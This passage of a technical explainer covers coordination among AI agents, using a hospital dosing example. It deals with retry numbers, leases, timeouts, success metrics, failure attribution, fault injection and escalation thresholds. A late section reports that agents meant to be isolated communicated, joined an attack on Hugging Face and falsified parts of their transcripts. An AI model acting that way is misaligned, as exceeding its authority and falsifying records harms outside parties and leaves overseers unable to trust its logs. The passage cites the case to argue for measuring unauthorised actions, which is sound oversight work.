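When Li let every service accept such numbers, agents used them in 98 percent of runs with faults, and the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. None of the 432 retries that kept the original number after a delayed request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a number or changed the number when they retried.

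Ordinary software should attach the number, because models don't always choose the right one. In RetryBench, the prompt also included a second, invalid number. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct number in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra made no such mistakes.

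The receiving system also has to keep the numbers until retries have stopped. RetryBench assumes it keeps them for 24 hours, so a retry after that could create a second order.

### Authority that expires

A repeat-safe number doesn't help when two people each believe the decision is theirs and send different orders. Suppose the agent stops waiting for the pharmacist at 19:20 and calls the on-call doctor. The pharmacist has been reading the request and still intends to answer it.

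A lease prevents this by giving authority an end time. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) describe a lease as a contract that gives its holder rights for a set term. They used leases to keep copies of files consistent. If a computer crashed while holding a lease, the others had to wait only until the lease expired. Shorter leases reduce that wait but need more frequent renewal. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements, a ten-second lease gave most of the benefit.

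The holder has less time than the issuer grants, because the message takes time to arrive and the two clocks may disagree:

usable time = term of the lease − delivery and processing time − allowance for clock error.

If the pharmacist's lease starts at 19:00 and lasts 20 minutes, and the hospital allows one minute for delivery and one for clock error, her screen should show 19:18 as the deadline for her decision.

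An end time isn't enough if the holder doesn't notice that it has passed. Kleppmann describes a program that gets a lease, freezes for longer than the lease lasts, then resumes and saves its change after another program has taken over. Checking the clock just before saving doesn't prevent this, since the program can freeze between the check and the save. The network can also delay a change that the program sent in time. In one incident at the code-sharing site GitHub, messages arrived about 90 seconds late.

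His solution is a fencing token, a number that rises with each new lease. If the pharmacist's lease is number 33 and the doctor's is 34, the chart rejects any order numbered 33 once it has processed one numbered 34. A late order from the pharmacist could still get through after the doctor takes over at 19:20 but before her first order reaches the chart. The hospital can prevent this by registering number 34 in the chart as soon as the doctor accepts the decision.

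The check has to happen at the last point before the action. A chart or an infusion pump can block an expired order, but no one can take back a tablet after the patient has swallowed it.

### The longest safe wait

A long timeout reduces the risk of abandoning a request too early, but it uses up the time left for a fallback. Let D be the time from the request to the deadline, F the time the fallback needs and W the waiting time. The fallback starts when the wait ends, so W + F must not exceed D. It follows that

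W ≤ D − F.

On the ward, the nurse needs the decision by 19:30, 30 minutes after the request, to prepare the 20:00 dose. The fallback is to call the on-call doctor, who needs 10 minutes to decide, so the agent can wait at most 20 minutes for the pharmacist. A driver alerted to take over from an automated car may have only seconds, but the same subtraction applies.

Suppose the pharmacist answers 99 percent of requests within 15 minutes and the rest eventually. A 15-minute timeout then abandons 1 percent of requests that she would have answered. The other percentages in this table are invented too:

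| Timeout | Requests abandoned | Time left for the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 30% | 25 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 1% | 15 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 0.4% | 10 minutes |
| 25 minutes | 0.2% | 5 minutes, which is too little |

If the doctor never needs more than 10 minutes, 20 minutes is the best of these choices. But F should be a time that the fallback almost always meets, not its average. If one call in twenty takes the doctor 18 minutes, the hospital may prefer a limit of 12 minutes, even though it will abandon more requests.

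The hospital also has to measure the pharmacist's response times correctly. If it counts only the requests she answered, she will seem easier to reach than she is. Her response times on quiet evenings won't apply when requests queue up.

The time limit is a maximum, so the agent can act sooner if it learns more. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes agents that can look up whether anybody is there to answer. If the pharmacist logged off at 19:02, the dose-checking agent has no reason to wait until 19:20. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes an agent that, while it waits, carries on with work that doesn't depend on the answer, keeps searching the records and withdraws the question if it finds the answer there. On the ward, a new kidney result might show that the usual dose is within the limit after all.

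### Timeouts inside timeouts

The orchestrator waits for the dose-checking agent, which waits for the pharmacist. If the orchestrator gives up after 15 minutes and starts a new dose check, the pharmacist receives a second request while the original agent is still waiting for her answer to the first. An outer timeout must therefore be longer than the total time allowed for the steps inside it.

The simplest way to ensure this is to pass the deadline as a clock time. Each party then subtracts the time it needs for its own work. If the orchestrator needs three minutes to record the decision before 19:30, it gives the dose-checking agent a deadline of 19:27. The agent subtracts 10 minutes for the doctor and stops waiting for the pharmacist at 19:17.

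Retries have to fit into the same period. For n attempts of t minutes each, with pauses of p minutes between them, the rule becomes

n × t + (n − 1) × p ≤ D − F.

Three attempts of six minutes with one-minute pauses take exactly 20 minutes. But if the messaging software also tries three times for each of the agent's attempts, the pharmacist could receive nine messages, and the total wait could far exceed the limit. Only one layer should handle retries. Hidden retries can also duplicate actions. In Li's tests, software that automatically repeated failed requests reduced the share of runs with exactly one action from 72 to 50 percent.

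A repeated message to a person should be a reminder about the same request. If each attempt expired after six minutes, the software would discard an answer that the pharmacist finished in the seventh minute. A reminder keeps the original request open for the full 20 minutes.

Separate limits can conflict even within one program. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* examines a program that displayed the time when it would stop waiting for an overloaded model provider. It stopped five to six minutes before that time because it first reached a separate limit on the number of waiting rounds. A nurse who relied on such a display would think the agent was still trying to reach the pharmacist after it had stopped.

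### What should happen when time runs out?

The main choices for a safe default are to stop, continue under the last approved instruction, reverse a change, or pass the decision to a second person.

| Default | Suitable when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The patient can safely go without the treatment for a while | The patient depends on it |
| Continue | The last approved instruction is still safe | Something has changed, such as her kidney function |
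| Reverse | The earlier state was safe and the system can restore it | The action has already had an effect that nobody can undo |
| Pass to a second person | Somebody with authority can decide before the deadline | That person is also unreachable |

Stopping can kill people, even though it often seems the most cautious choice. Suppose a patient in intensive care needs a continuous infusion to keep her blood pressure up, and an agent asks for approval to change the rate. If nobody answers and the agent stops the pump, her blood pressure could collapse within minutes. Continuing at the last approved rate is usually much safer while somebody finds a doctor.

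Continuing and stopping the blood thinner both carry risks, but that patient probably has more time than the one on the infusion, so it makes sense to pass the decision to the on-call doctor. A hospital therefore shouldn't use one default for every medicine. Escalation can't continue indefinitely, so the hospital also needs an automatic action if the doctor doesn't answer either.

Silence should never count as approval. When a wait expires in *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for coordinating groups of agents, the question stays open and the software doesn't treat the missing result as accepted. It can send the question to the responsible agent's superior with the original request and the evidence. The system in *Research-Native by Construction* likewise never approves high-risk actions or requests for permission automatically, however much freedom the user has given the agent.

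There is little evidence here about what agents do when nobody answers. Li ran a version of the test in which the operator never replied, and the duplicate rate was 26 percent, compared with 28 percent when the operator did reply. This is mildly reassuring, but models with a protective layer of software consulted the operator in only 6 percent of runs, so the test barely measures how they handle silence.

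A handoff also needs a rule for late answers. In *Faramesh* (2026), a system that controls which actions agents may carry out, a person's approval only updates the record. The software then checks the action against the current rules and circumstances again before starting it. If the pharmacist approves a dose at 19:50, the software can find the doctor's 19:28 decision and keep a second order out of the chart.

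## How is coordination success measured?

The coordination success rate is the share of handoffs, or of whole tasks, that end correctly, with authority and in time. The same month of work can look 94 percent successful if a hospital counts handoffs and 61 percent successful if it counts tasks, so the figure means little without its unit. These are the main measures:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
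| Success per handoff | completed handoffs ÷ handoffs offered |
| Success per task | tasks completed correctly ÷ tasks started |
| Conflict rate | handoffs ending in conflict ÷ handoffs offered |
| Deadlock rate | handoffs ending in deadlock ÷ handoffs offered |
| Timeout rate | handoffs ending in timeout ÷ handoffs offered |
| Time to recovery | median of (time when the work is back in order − time of the failure) |
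| Coordination gap | success rate of one agent doing the whole job − success rate of several agents sharing it |

A handoff counts as completed only if it meets all four conditions of success. A correct result is not enough. Measuring the coordination gap requires the same tasks on both sides of the comparison. In CooperBench, the gap for GPT-5 was 20 percentage points.

An overall rate can hide which handoffs fail most often. Suppose a system makes 200 handoffs to people, of which 40 time out, and 1,800 between agents, of which 12 time out. The overall timeout rate is 2.6 percent, but the rate is 20 percent for handoffs to people and 0.7 percent for handoffs between agents. A hospital that plans to send its pharmacists twice as many requests needs the 20 percent figure. Published rates also use different units. DPBench reports its deadlock rate per run of a game, which can't be converted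 into a rate per handoff.

Time to recovery starts at the failure itself, even if nobody notices until later, and ends when one party has clear authority again and the record is correct. The calculation has to include failures that never recover. Suppose eight handoffs deadlock, and six recover after 4, 6, 7, 9, 15 and 22 minutes while two are still stuck when the shift ends. The six that recovered took 10.5 minutes on average, but this leaves out the two worst cases. The median of all eight is 12 minutes, however long the last two take. On the ward, the number that recovered before the dose was due probably matters more than the mean or the median.

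### One end state for each handoff

Every handoff should end in exactly one state: complete, conflict, deadlock or timeout. The counts then add up to the number of handoffs, so nobody counts a failure twice or leaves one out.

Failures can overlap, so classifying them requires a rule. Suppose two agents enter opposite instructions in the chart (a conflict), each waits for the other to withdraw (a deadlock), and the deadline passes (a timeout). One workable rule is to record the earliest failure as the end state and list the later ones in a separate field. The hospital should choose its rule before it sees the results, so that it isn't tempted to pick the one that makes the worst category look smaller.

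The rule for classifying failures changes the rate of each failure type but not the success rate. Each party in a deadlock sees only that it has received no response, so software that doesn't check for cycles of parties waiting on each other will record the deadlock as a timeout. DPBench's deadlock rate, by contrast, includes some timeouts. The count also depends on whether the unit is a deadlock or a deadlocked handoff. Each deadlock involves at least two parties, so eight deadlocked handoffs may be only four deadlocks.

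Some handoffs will still be open when the analyst closes the log. Suppose 30 are open and 2,000 have finished, 1,880 of them successfully. Leaving out the 30 probably overstates the success rate, because slow handoffs are more likely to fail. If all 30 fail, the rate is 92.6 percent, and if all succeed, it is 94.1 percent. It is simpler to wait until the last deadline has passed and then count anything still open as a timeout. A handoff stays open after a receiver refuses it, because the sender can still offer the work to someone else in time.

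### A log of 2,000 handoffs

Here is an invented log for one month, in which every deadline has passed:

| End state | Handoffs | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1,880 | 94.0% | 92.9–95.0% |
| Conflict | 60 | 3.0% | 2.3–3.8% |
| Deadlock | 8 | 0.4% | 0.2–0.8% |
| Timeout | 52 | 2.6% | 2.0–3.4% |

The last column is the Wilson interval. For an observed share p̂ among n handoffs, its ends are

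[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent. If the hospital could repeat the month many times under the same conditions, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari preferred Wilson intervals for their deadlock rates because the more familiar formula, p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly for proportions close to 0 or 1. After a test with no failures, the familiar formula gives an interval from zero to zero, however short the test was, while the Wilson interval still extends above zero.

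The log gives a fairly precise success rate but not a precise deadlock rate, which could really be half or twice the observed 0.4 percent. If deadlocks fell from eight to five in the month after a software change, the drop could easily be due to chance.

### From handoffs to tasks

Suppose each of the ward's tasks needs eight handoffs, and the task succeeds only if all eight do. If the handoffs succeed or fail independently, the share of successful tasks is

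0.94⁸ ≈ 0.61, or 61 percent.

The ends of the handoff interval give 55 and 66 percent. To get 94 percent of tasks right, the ward would need about 99.2 percent of its handoffs to succeed.

Handoff failures may not be independent, and the number of successful tasks depends on how the failures are distributed. The 2,000 handoffs make up 250 tasks, and 120 handoffs failed. If every failure was in a different task, 130 tasks succeeded, or 52 percent. If each affected task had eight failures, only 15 tasks failed and 94 percent succeeded. The log of individual handoffs is consistent with both cases and everything in between, so the hospital should record which task each handoff belongs to and count successful tasks directly.

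Multiplying the success rates of individual handoffs also doesn't account for recovery from errors. A pharmacist may notice a wrong entry from the third handoff and correct it at the fifth, so the task may succeed even though the third handoff failed.

### Errors recorded as successes

The log has a more serious problem, because "complete" is only what the software recorded. Suppose a pharmacist takes a random sample of 200 of the 1,880 completed handoffs, checks them against the charts and finds 6 errors, or 3 percent. The best estimate of the true success rate is then

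0.94 × (1 − 0.03) ≈ 0.912, or 91.2 percent.

Over eight independent handoffs, the corrected rate means that 48 percent of tasks succeed instead of 61. The corrected success rate per handoff lies outside the original confidence interval of 92.9 to 95.0 percent because that interval accounts for sampling error but not for false entries. The audit sample is also small. Its 6 errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate between 1.4 and 6.4 percent, which puts the success rate per handoff between about 88 and 93 percent, even before accounting for uncertainty in the log itself.

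Unnoticed errors may be common. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged messages between language-model agents. Among 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records, 20.7 percent gave no immediate sign of failure. When only part of a message arrived, the proportion was 76.2 percent. The receiver could still read the partial message and often accepted it without the missing evidence. The researchers caused these failures, so a hospital can't use the percentages to correct its own log, but they are a good reason to audit it.

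Checking every handoff by hand takes too much work, so developers often use automated graders. An ordinary program can compare the time of an approval with its deadline or look up who was allowed to give it. It is harder to check whether a nurse received all the information she needed, so a language model usually judges that.

The hospital can correct for a grader's mistakes if it knows how often they occur. Let a be the share of good handoffs that the grader accepts and b the share of bad ones that it also accepts. If the grader accepts a share g of the whole log, the true success rate is

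s = (g − b) ÷ (a − b).

If a grader accepts 99 percent of successful handoffs and 40 percent of failed ones, and it accepts 94 percent of all handoffs in the log, the true success rate is 91.5 percent. To find the first two rates, people have to check a sample of handoffs that the grader has also judged, including some that failed. These rates change when the work changes. A grader that caught most wrong doses last month may miss most errors of a new kind.

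A grader built on the same model as the agents is especially risky. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents built on similar models can share weaknesses and fail on the same inputs. If a dose-checking agent misreads "0.5 mg" on a scanned page, the grader may misread it the same way and approve the result.

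### Failures too rare to see

Some failures are so serious that the hospital wants them to occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 handoffs. A test without a single failure is encouraging, but it has to be long. If the true failure rate is p and the handoffs are independent, the chance of no failures in n handoffs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more with 95 percent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 percent:

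(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a test needs 29,956 handoffs without a failure, or about 47,000 if it was designed to allow one. A month with 2,000 flawless handoffs would support only a rate below about 1 in 670.

At 50 handoffs a day, the hospital would need 600 days to reach 30,000. It will probably have changed its language model by then, and the earlier results may not apply to the new one.

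Handoffs also share causes, such as a network fault or a badly worded instruction, so they are rarely independent. A standard correction for samples that come in groups gives an effective number of

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

handoffs, where m is the number in each group and ρ measures how strongly the results within a group agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose the 30,000 handoffs come from 300 evenings with 100 each. With ρ = 0.05, they are worth about 5,000 independent handoffs and support a rate below 1 in 1,700. The hospital would need nearly 180,000 to reach its target. With ρ = 1, every evening either goes entirely well or entirely badly, so 30,000 handoffs are worth only 300. The correction is rough for rare failures, and ρ is hard to estimate when nothing has failed yet.

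Observing a system under varied conditions helps more than observing it for longer. A thousand quiet evenings won't show what happens when the clocks change if the clocks didn't change during any of them.

### Repeated runs

An agent may handle a case correctly today and fail on the same case tomorrow. To measure this, a tester runs each simulated case several times and estimates how often k fresh runs would all succeed. For a case with c successes in n runs, the estimate is

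C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 9 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, this is 84 ÷ 120, or 70 percent. The tester then averages the estimates over all cases.

An average success rate can't replace a measure of how many cases a system gets right on every run. Suppose two systems run each case eight times, and both succeed in 90 percent of runs. The first has a 90 percent chance of success on each run of every case, so it gets all eight runs right in only 43 percent of cases. The second always succeeds on nine cases out of ten and always fails on the tenth, so it gets all eight runs right in 90 percent of cases. The second is easier to make safe because a hospital can find the difficult cases and send them to a pharmacist, whereas the first system could fail on any patient.

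*ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines repeated runs with changes that shouldn't affect the result, such as synonyms, another date format or a different order of the requirements. It also introduces harder changes, such as irrelevant information and corrections in the middle of a task, and makes some of the agents' tools fail. This is closer to real work than repeating identical requests. But the main experiment used two runs per setting, with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. An agent that fails 10 percent of the time passes both runs 81 percent of the time if they are independent, so detecting small differences would take many more runs.

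### Severity

In a success rate, a late reminder and a fatal overdose each count as one failure. Reid and colleagues (2025) distinguish a failure mode, which is a way something can go wrong, from a risk, which also includes how likely and how severe the failure is. They leave each organisation to assess severity because it depends heavily on where the agents work.

One way to include severity is to give every kind of failure a weight and calculate the average harm per handoff:

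H = (1/N) × Σ nₖwₖ,

where N is the number of handoffs, nₖ the number of failures of kind k and wₖ their weight. Here are the ward's failures, including the 56 unnoticed errors that the audit suggests, with invented weights:

| Failure | Number | Weight | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Timeout | 52 | 2 | 104 |
| Deadlock | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Unnoticed error | 56 | 20 | 1,120 |

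The total is 1,324, or 0.66 per handoff, and unnoticed errors account for 85 percent of it. With a weight of 5 instead of 20, they would still make up more than half. So the ward should probably improve its checks before it works on deadlocks, although the original log contained no unnoticed errors.

The weights are judgements about how bad each outcome is, and clinicians may reasonably disagree about them. The weights should also depend on the case, because a timeout over a blood thinner is usually worse than one over a vitamin tablet. A weighted average also lets many small improvements make up for a death. A hospital should therefore set a separate limit on failures that could kill, and apply it regardless of improvements elsewhere.

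### Which agent and which step caused the failure?

Once the hospital knows how often handoffs fail, it needs to know where to repair them. Failure attribution identifies the agent and the step responsible for a failed task. An attribution method can be measured by its agent accuracy, the share of failed tasks in which it identifies the right agent, and its step accuracy, the share in which it identifies the exact step. Identifying the step is harder because one agent may act many times.

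Most research uses Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs labelled by experts. Of these, 126 come from automatically generated teams of agents and 58 from a hand-designed system whose logs have up to 130 steps. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked current models directly which step was responsible for the failure. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a specialised method, EMFA, which traces information backwards from the visible failure, picks up to four suspicious steps and uses a model to judge whether repairing each one would have made the task succeed.

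| Method | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step | Hand-designed system: agent | Hand-designed system: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |

The best methods find the right agent in about two-thirds to four-fifths of cases and the right step in about two-fifths to a half. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 logs. If so, the difference between 39.3 and 35.7 percent is a single log. With 11 correct answers out of 28, the true step accuracy could be anywhere from 24 to 58 percent. EMFA's results come from the full set, so the comparison between the last row and the others is also rough.

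More complete logs make it easier to find the cause of a failure. Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not everything it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers can't reliably find the cause from such a log in at least 21 percent of Who&When's cases. Their own set of 220 failed runs includes the agents' inputs, instructions and tools. An agent searching these fuller logs found the right step in 30.3 percent of cases, compared with about 17 percent when it saw only outputs. Letting it rerun the system from a suspicious step raised this to 33.3 percent. These results also assume that the investigator knows the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, the 33.3 percent fell to 27.6 percent.

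The models they used are older than those Zheng and colleagues tested, and newer ones might do better. But experts also disagree. Before the experts discussed the difficult cases, their Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what "responsible" means. Suppose the compiling agent writes 10 mg instead of 1 mg, and the dose-checking agent approves it. Liao and colleagues would attribute the failure to the compiling agent, because its step is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues would attribute it to the dose-checking agent, because the task was still recoverable until that agent missed the error. Both answers are useful, since the hospital may want to fix both steps, but a table of failures per agent will depend on which definition is used.

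A tool with 39 percent step accuracy would identify the right step in about 47 of the ward's 120 recorded failures. That can help an engineer decide where to look first, but it isn't accurate enough to justify replacing an agent, let alone blaming a member of staff.

### Fair comparisons

If a hospital compares four agents with one but gives the four a newer model or access to more records, any improvement could come from those instead of the teamwork. In CooperBench, the single agent had the advantage because it knew both requests from the start, so any better result it got could come from that knowledge.

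*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* tried to separate these effects using questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Five arrangements of agents used the same model, tools, prompt template and limit on the length of each answer. Web search was off, and the events were settled after the model's training data ended. The researchers let the total amount of computing vary and reported it with the results. The design is better than most, but it used only 100 questions, and no difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

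Detecting small differences in success rates requires large samples. The hospital would need about 2,500 independent handoffs with each system to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 94 percent success rate from a 92 percent one at the usual 5 percent significance level. Giving both systems the same cases usually reduces that number, because case difficulty then affects both equally.

### Causing faults on purpose

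In fault injection, a tester deliberately causes failures in a simulation and observes what follows, because waiting for a network to fail at the worst possible moment could take years. Zhou and colleagues put a program between sender and receiver that could drop, delay, duplicate or damage a message after the sender had written it. In runs without a fault, messages passed through the same program unchanged, so its presence couldn't explain the difference between runs with and without faults.

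The study by Zhou and colleagues has more than 29,000 runs over 100 tasks. A scheduled fault may never happen, because the run can end before the chosen message is sent. Counting such runs would make the agents look more robust than they are, so the researchers checked that each fault had reached its target, which left 15,882 faults for analysis. Of these, 80.2 percent ended in a failed task. In 1,457 runs, the fault disturbed later work but the agents still completed the task, and these are the runs to study to learn how agents recover.

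The effect of a fault depended on where it occurred. In administrative tasks, agents working in a sequence or a hierarchy failed every time the message handing evidence to the agent making the final check or decision was deliberately suppressed. A flat arrangement, in which the evidence could still reach that agent by another path, succeeded in at least 94.4 percent of runs with each of three models. Across all tasks, switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19.3 to 27.0 percent of the failures, while switching the model rescued only 0.2 to 4.5 percent. These results further support giving receivers access to the original record, but the flat arrangement did not prevent failure when the same fault cut off every path to the evidence.

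An injected fault also has to be visible in the log, or someone may later mistake it for a natural one. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that marks the fault on the affected step, whether a message, a model call or a tool call.

The success rate under injected faults doesn't predict the rate in an ordinary month, because most messages on a real network arrive intact. Zhou and colleagues' flat arrangement completed 53.0 percent of tasks when something went wrong with a message. To estimate everyday success, the hospital would have to weight each fault by how often it occurs there. Fault injection can also test only the faults that somebody has thought of.

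### Trials in stages

Reid and colleagues' 2025 report recommends staged testing, in which exposure to possible harm increases gradually as evidence accumulates. No single test is enough, the report argues, so organisations should combine simulations, records of real work, comparisons with a baseline and attempts to make the system fail. On the ward, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What the agents may do | What the stage can't measure |
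|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Work on old or invented cases | How real staff respond |
| Shadow operation | Read live records and make proposals that nobody acts on | Timeouts with people, because nobody has to answer |
| Supervised use | Act after a person has approved each step | How the agents perform without that person |
| Limited use | Act alone on low-risk medicines on one ward | Rare failures, and results on other wards |

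The hospital should decide in advance what each stage must achieve. It might require 3,000 handoffs in shadow operation without a serious error, which would support a serious error rate below 1 in 1,000 if the handoffs were independent. It should also write down which results would send the agents back a stage. A new model or a major change to the instructions should restart at least part of the process.

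At every stage, the success rate with agents should be compared with the rate people achieve without them. If nurses and pharmacists complete 90 percent of handoffs correctly on their own, 91.2 percent with agents may be an improvement, but it is worse if they already complete 98 percent. A hospital that has never counted its own handoff failures can't tell whether agents have helped.

### Good coordination on unauthorised work

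Agents could score well on all these measures while working together on something that nobody has allowed. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a security test with many agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated anyway and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

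Much of this was effective if judged only as teamwork. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others divided their share and passed it on. The agents developed signals such as "hold", "veto" and "stop", and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. According to METR, they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. They would have scored well on a measure based on finished assignments and avoided deadlocks. The incident shows that coordination and obedience to limits are separate abilities, though a single incident can't show how often agents behave like this.

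Authorisation therefore belongs in the definition of success. The hospital can count a handoff as complete only if every action in it was within the agents' authority, and also report

unauthorised action rate = actions outside the agents' authority ÷ all actions.

The agents' own log isn't enough to calculate this rate. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, and some communication was missing from its data. It also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The hospital should compare the agents' log with records the agents can't change, such as the chart's history of who edited what.

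The handoff completion rate should be reported separately from the number of actions agents take without permission. If a ward completes 99 percent of its handoffs but an agent makes three dose changes without permission, the hospital should report all three changes, even if every dose was right.

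## When should an agent escalate to a person?

An agent should escalate when it has no authority to decide, or when acting alone would probably do more harm than asking. It should escalate the blood thinner dose above the limit because hospital rules reserve that decision for the pharmacist. Other cases call for judgement. Suppose the same patient takes a painkiller whose dose is within the hospital's limits, so the dose-checking agent is allowed to clear it. But the right dose depends on her weight, and the weight in her chart is two months old, so the agent has to choose between clearing the dose and asking the pharmacist.

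### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right, E the cost of an error and A the cost of asking. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E, and asking costs A. The agent should therefore act if

(1 − p) × E < A, or equivalently p > 1 − A/E.

The escalation threshold is 1 − A/E. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost if the agent's estimates of p are accurate. They also point out that every action involves a choice about whether to escalate, since an agent that carries on has chosen not to ask.

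Suppose the hospital assigns a loss of 200 to an average dosing error and, on the same scale, a loss of 2 to a pharmacist's review. The threshold is 1 − 2/200 = 0.99. If the agent estimates a 98 percent chance that the painkiller's dose is right, clearing it has an expected loss of 0.02 × 200 = 4, which is more than the review's 2, so the agent should ask. At 99.5 percent, the expected loss is 1, so it should clear the dose.

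In this model, asking takes no time and the person is always right. The extension below is not from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's paper, and its numbers are invented. It adds a cost of 3 for the delay and assumes the pharmacist gets 0.5 percent of reviews wrong, at the same cost of 200 per error. The last row also allows for a 10 percent chance that she doesn't answer, in which case the safe default costs 40.

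| Included in the cost of asking | Total cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 2 | 0.99 |
| Review and delay | 5 | 0.975 |
| Review, delay and reviewer errors | 6 | 0.97 |
| All of these, and possible silence | 9.9 | 0.95 |

With D for the cost of delay and r for the reviewer's error rate, the threshold in the third row is

1 − (A + D)/E − r = 1 − 5/200 − 0.005 = 0.97.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) already derives a formula of the same form for an agent that hands its work to a stronger model instead of a person.

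The value of r has to come from the cases the agent would escalate, which are probably harder than average. In a test by Shaikh on 257 programming tasks, the stronger model solved 80.9 percent of all tasks but only 55.7 percent of those the weaker model had failed. If the pharmacist is wrong in 2 percent of the difficult cases instead of 0.5 percent, the threshold falls from 0.97 to 0.955.

### What the rule assumes

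The agent's confidence has to be calibrated, meaning that about 97 percent of the decisions it rates at 97 percent are right. If it is overconfident by three percentage points and the threshold is 0.97, it will act alone when its true chance of being right is only 94 percent. Acting then has an expected cost of 12, twice the cost of asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident. The next section covers how well current models are calibrated.

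An agent's confidence estimates need to be calibrated, but they also need to differ between easy and difficult cases. An agent that reports 95 percent confidence for every dose, and gets 95 percent of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone find the wrong doses.

The penalties assigned to errors also have to be roughly right. If a slightly weak painkiller and a fatal overdose both have a penalty of 200, the agent will be too cautious about the painkiller and too bold about the overdose. A separate penalty for each medicine would help, but someone with clinical authority has to set it.

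The cost of delay also changes during the evening. Suppose it rises from 3 at 19:00 to 30 at 19:25, because the nurse needs a decision by 19:30. The threshold given by the formula then falls from 0.97 to 0.835, and the agent would clear doses that it would have referred to the pharmacist 25 minutes earlier. This may be correct if a late dose is that harmful. But an agent could then clear more doses itself by asking late, so the hospital should fix the latest time for a request in advance.

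Finally, somebody has to be available to answer. Asking has greater downsides when many agents need the same person at once, as discussed in a later section.

### Learning when to defer

A threshold on the agent's confidence treats all uncertain cases alike, even though the pharmacist may be much better than the agent at some and no better at others. Research on learning to defer addresses this problem. Shaikh explains that a program that learns to defer learns together how to make its own predictions and when to pass a case to an outside expert. This research grew out of work on programs that may decline to answer, which goes back at least to 1970.

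For example, suppose the agent is right about 95 percent of handwritten doses and 95 percent of dose calculations for patients with failing kidneys. The pharmacist is right about 99 percent of the first and 96 percent of the second. With errors at 200 and asking at 5, including delay, the comparison looks like this:

| Type of case | Agent alone | Pharmacist | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten dose | 0.05 × 200 = 10 | 5 + 0.01 × 200 = 7 | Ask |
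| Kidney calculation | 0.05 × 200 = 10 | 5 + 0.04 × 200 = 13 | Act |

The agent's confidence is the same in both rows, so no single threshold could make both choices correctly.

To learn this, the program needs past cases that include the agent's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer. A hospital rarely has all three, because pharmacists don't usually review doses that an agent has already cleared. What the program learns also depends on whose answers are in the records. If an experienced pharmacist retires, the program may keep escalating cases that her successor finds difficult.

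### Escalating in the middle of a task

The basic rule applies to a finished decision, but an agent may detect much earlier that a task is going badly. Shaikh's paper (August 2026) treats the choice of when to hand over as a problem in optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to stop waiting for more information. After every step, a small "junior" model re-estimates the probability that its finished answer will be right. If the estimate falls too low, it hands the task to a stronger "senior" model.

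The updates follow Bayes' rule. Suppose the junior model succeeds on 60 percent of tasks, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. It then shows a signal, such as high uncertainty about its next word, that is twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones. This halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, or a 43 percent chance of success. A second such signal lowers the estimate to 27 percent. The program has to learn from past runs how often each signal preceded a failure, because, as Shaikh stresses, uncertainty about the next word is not itself the probability of failure.

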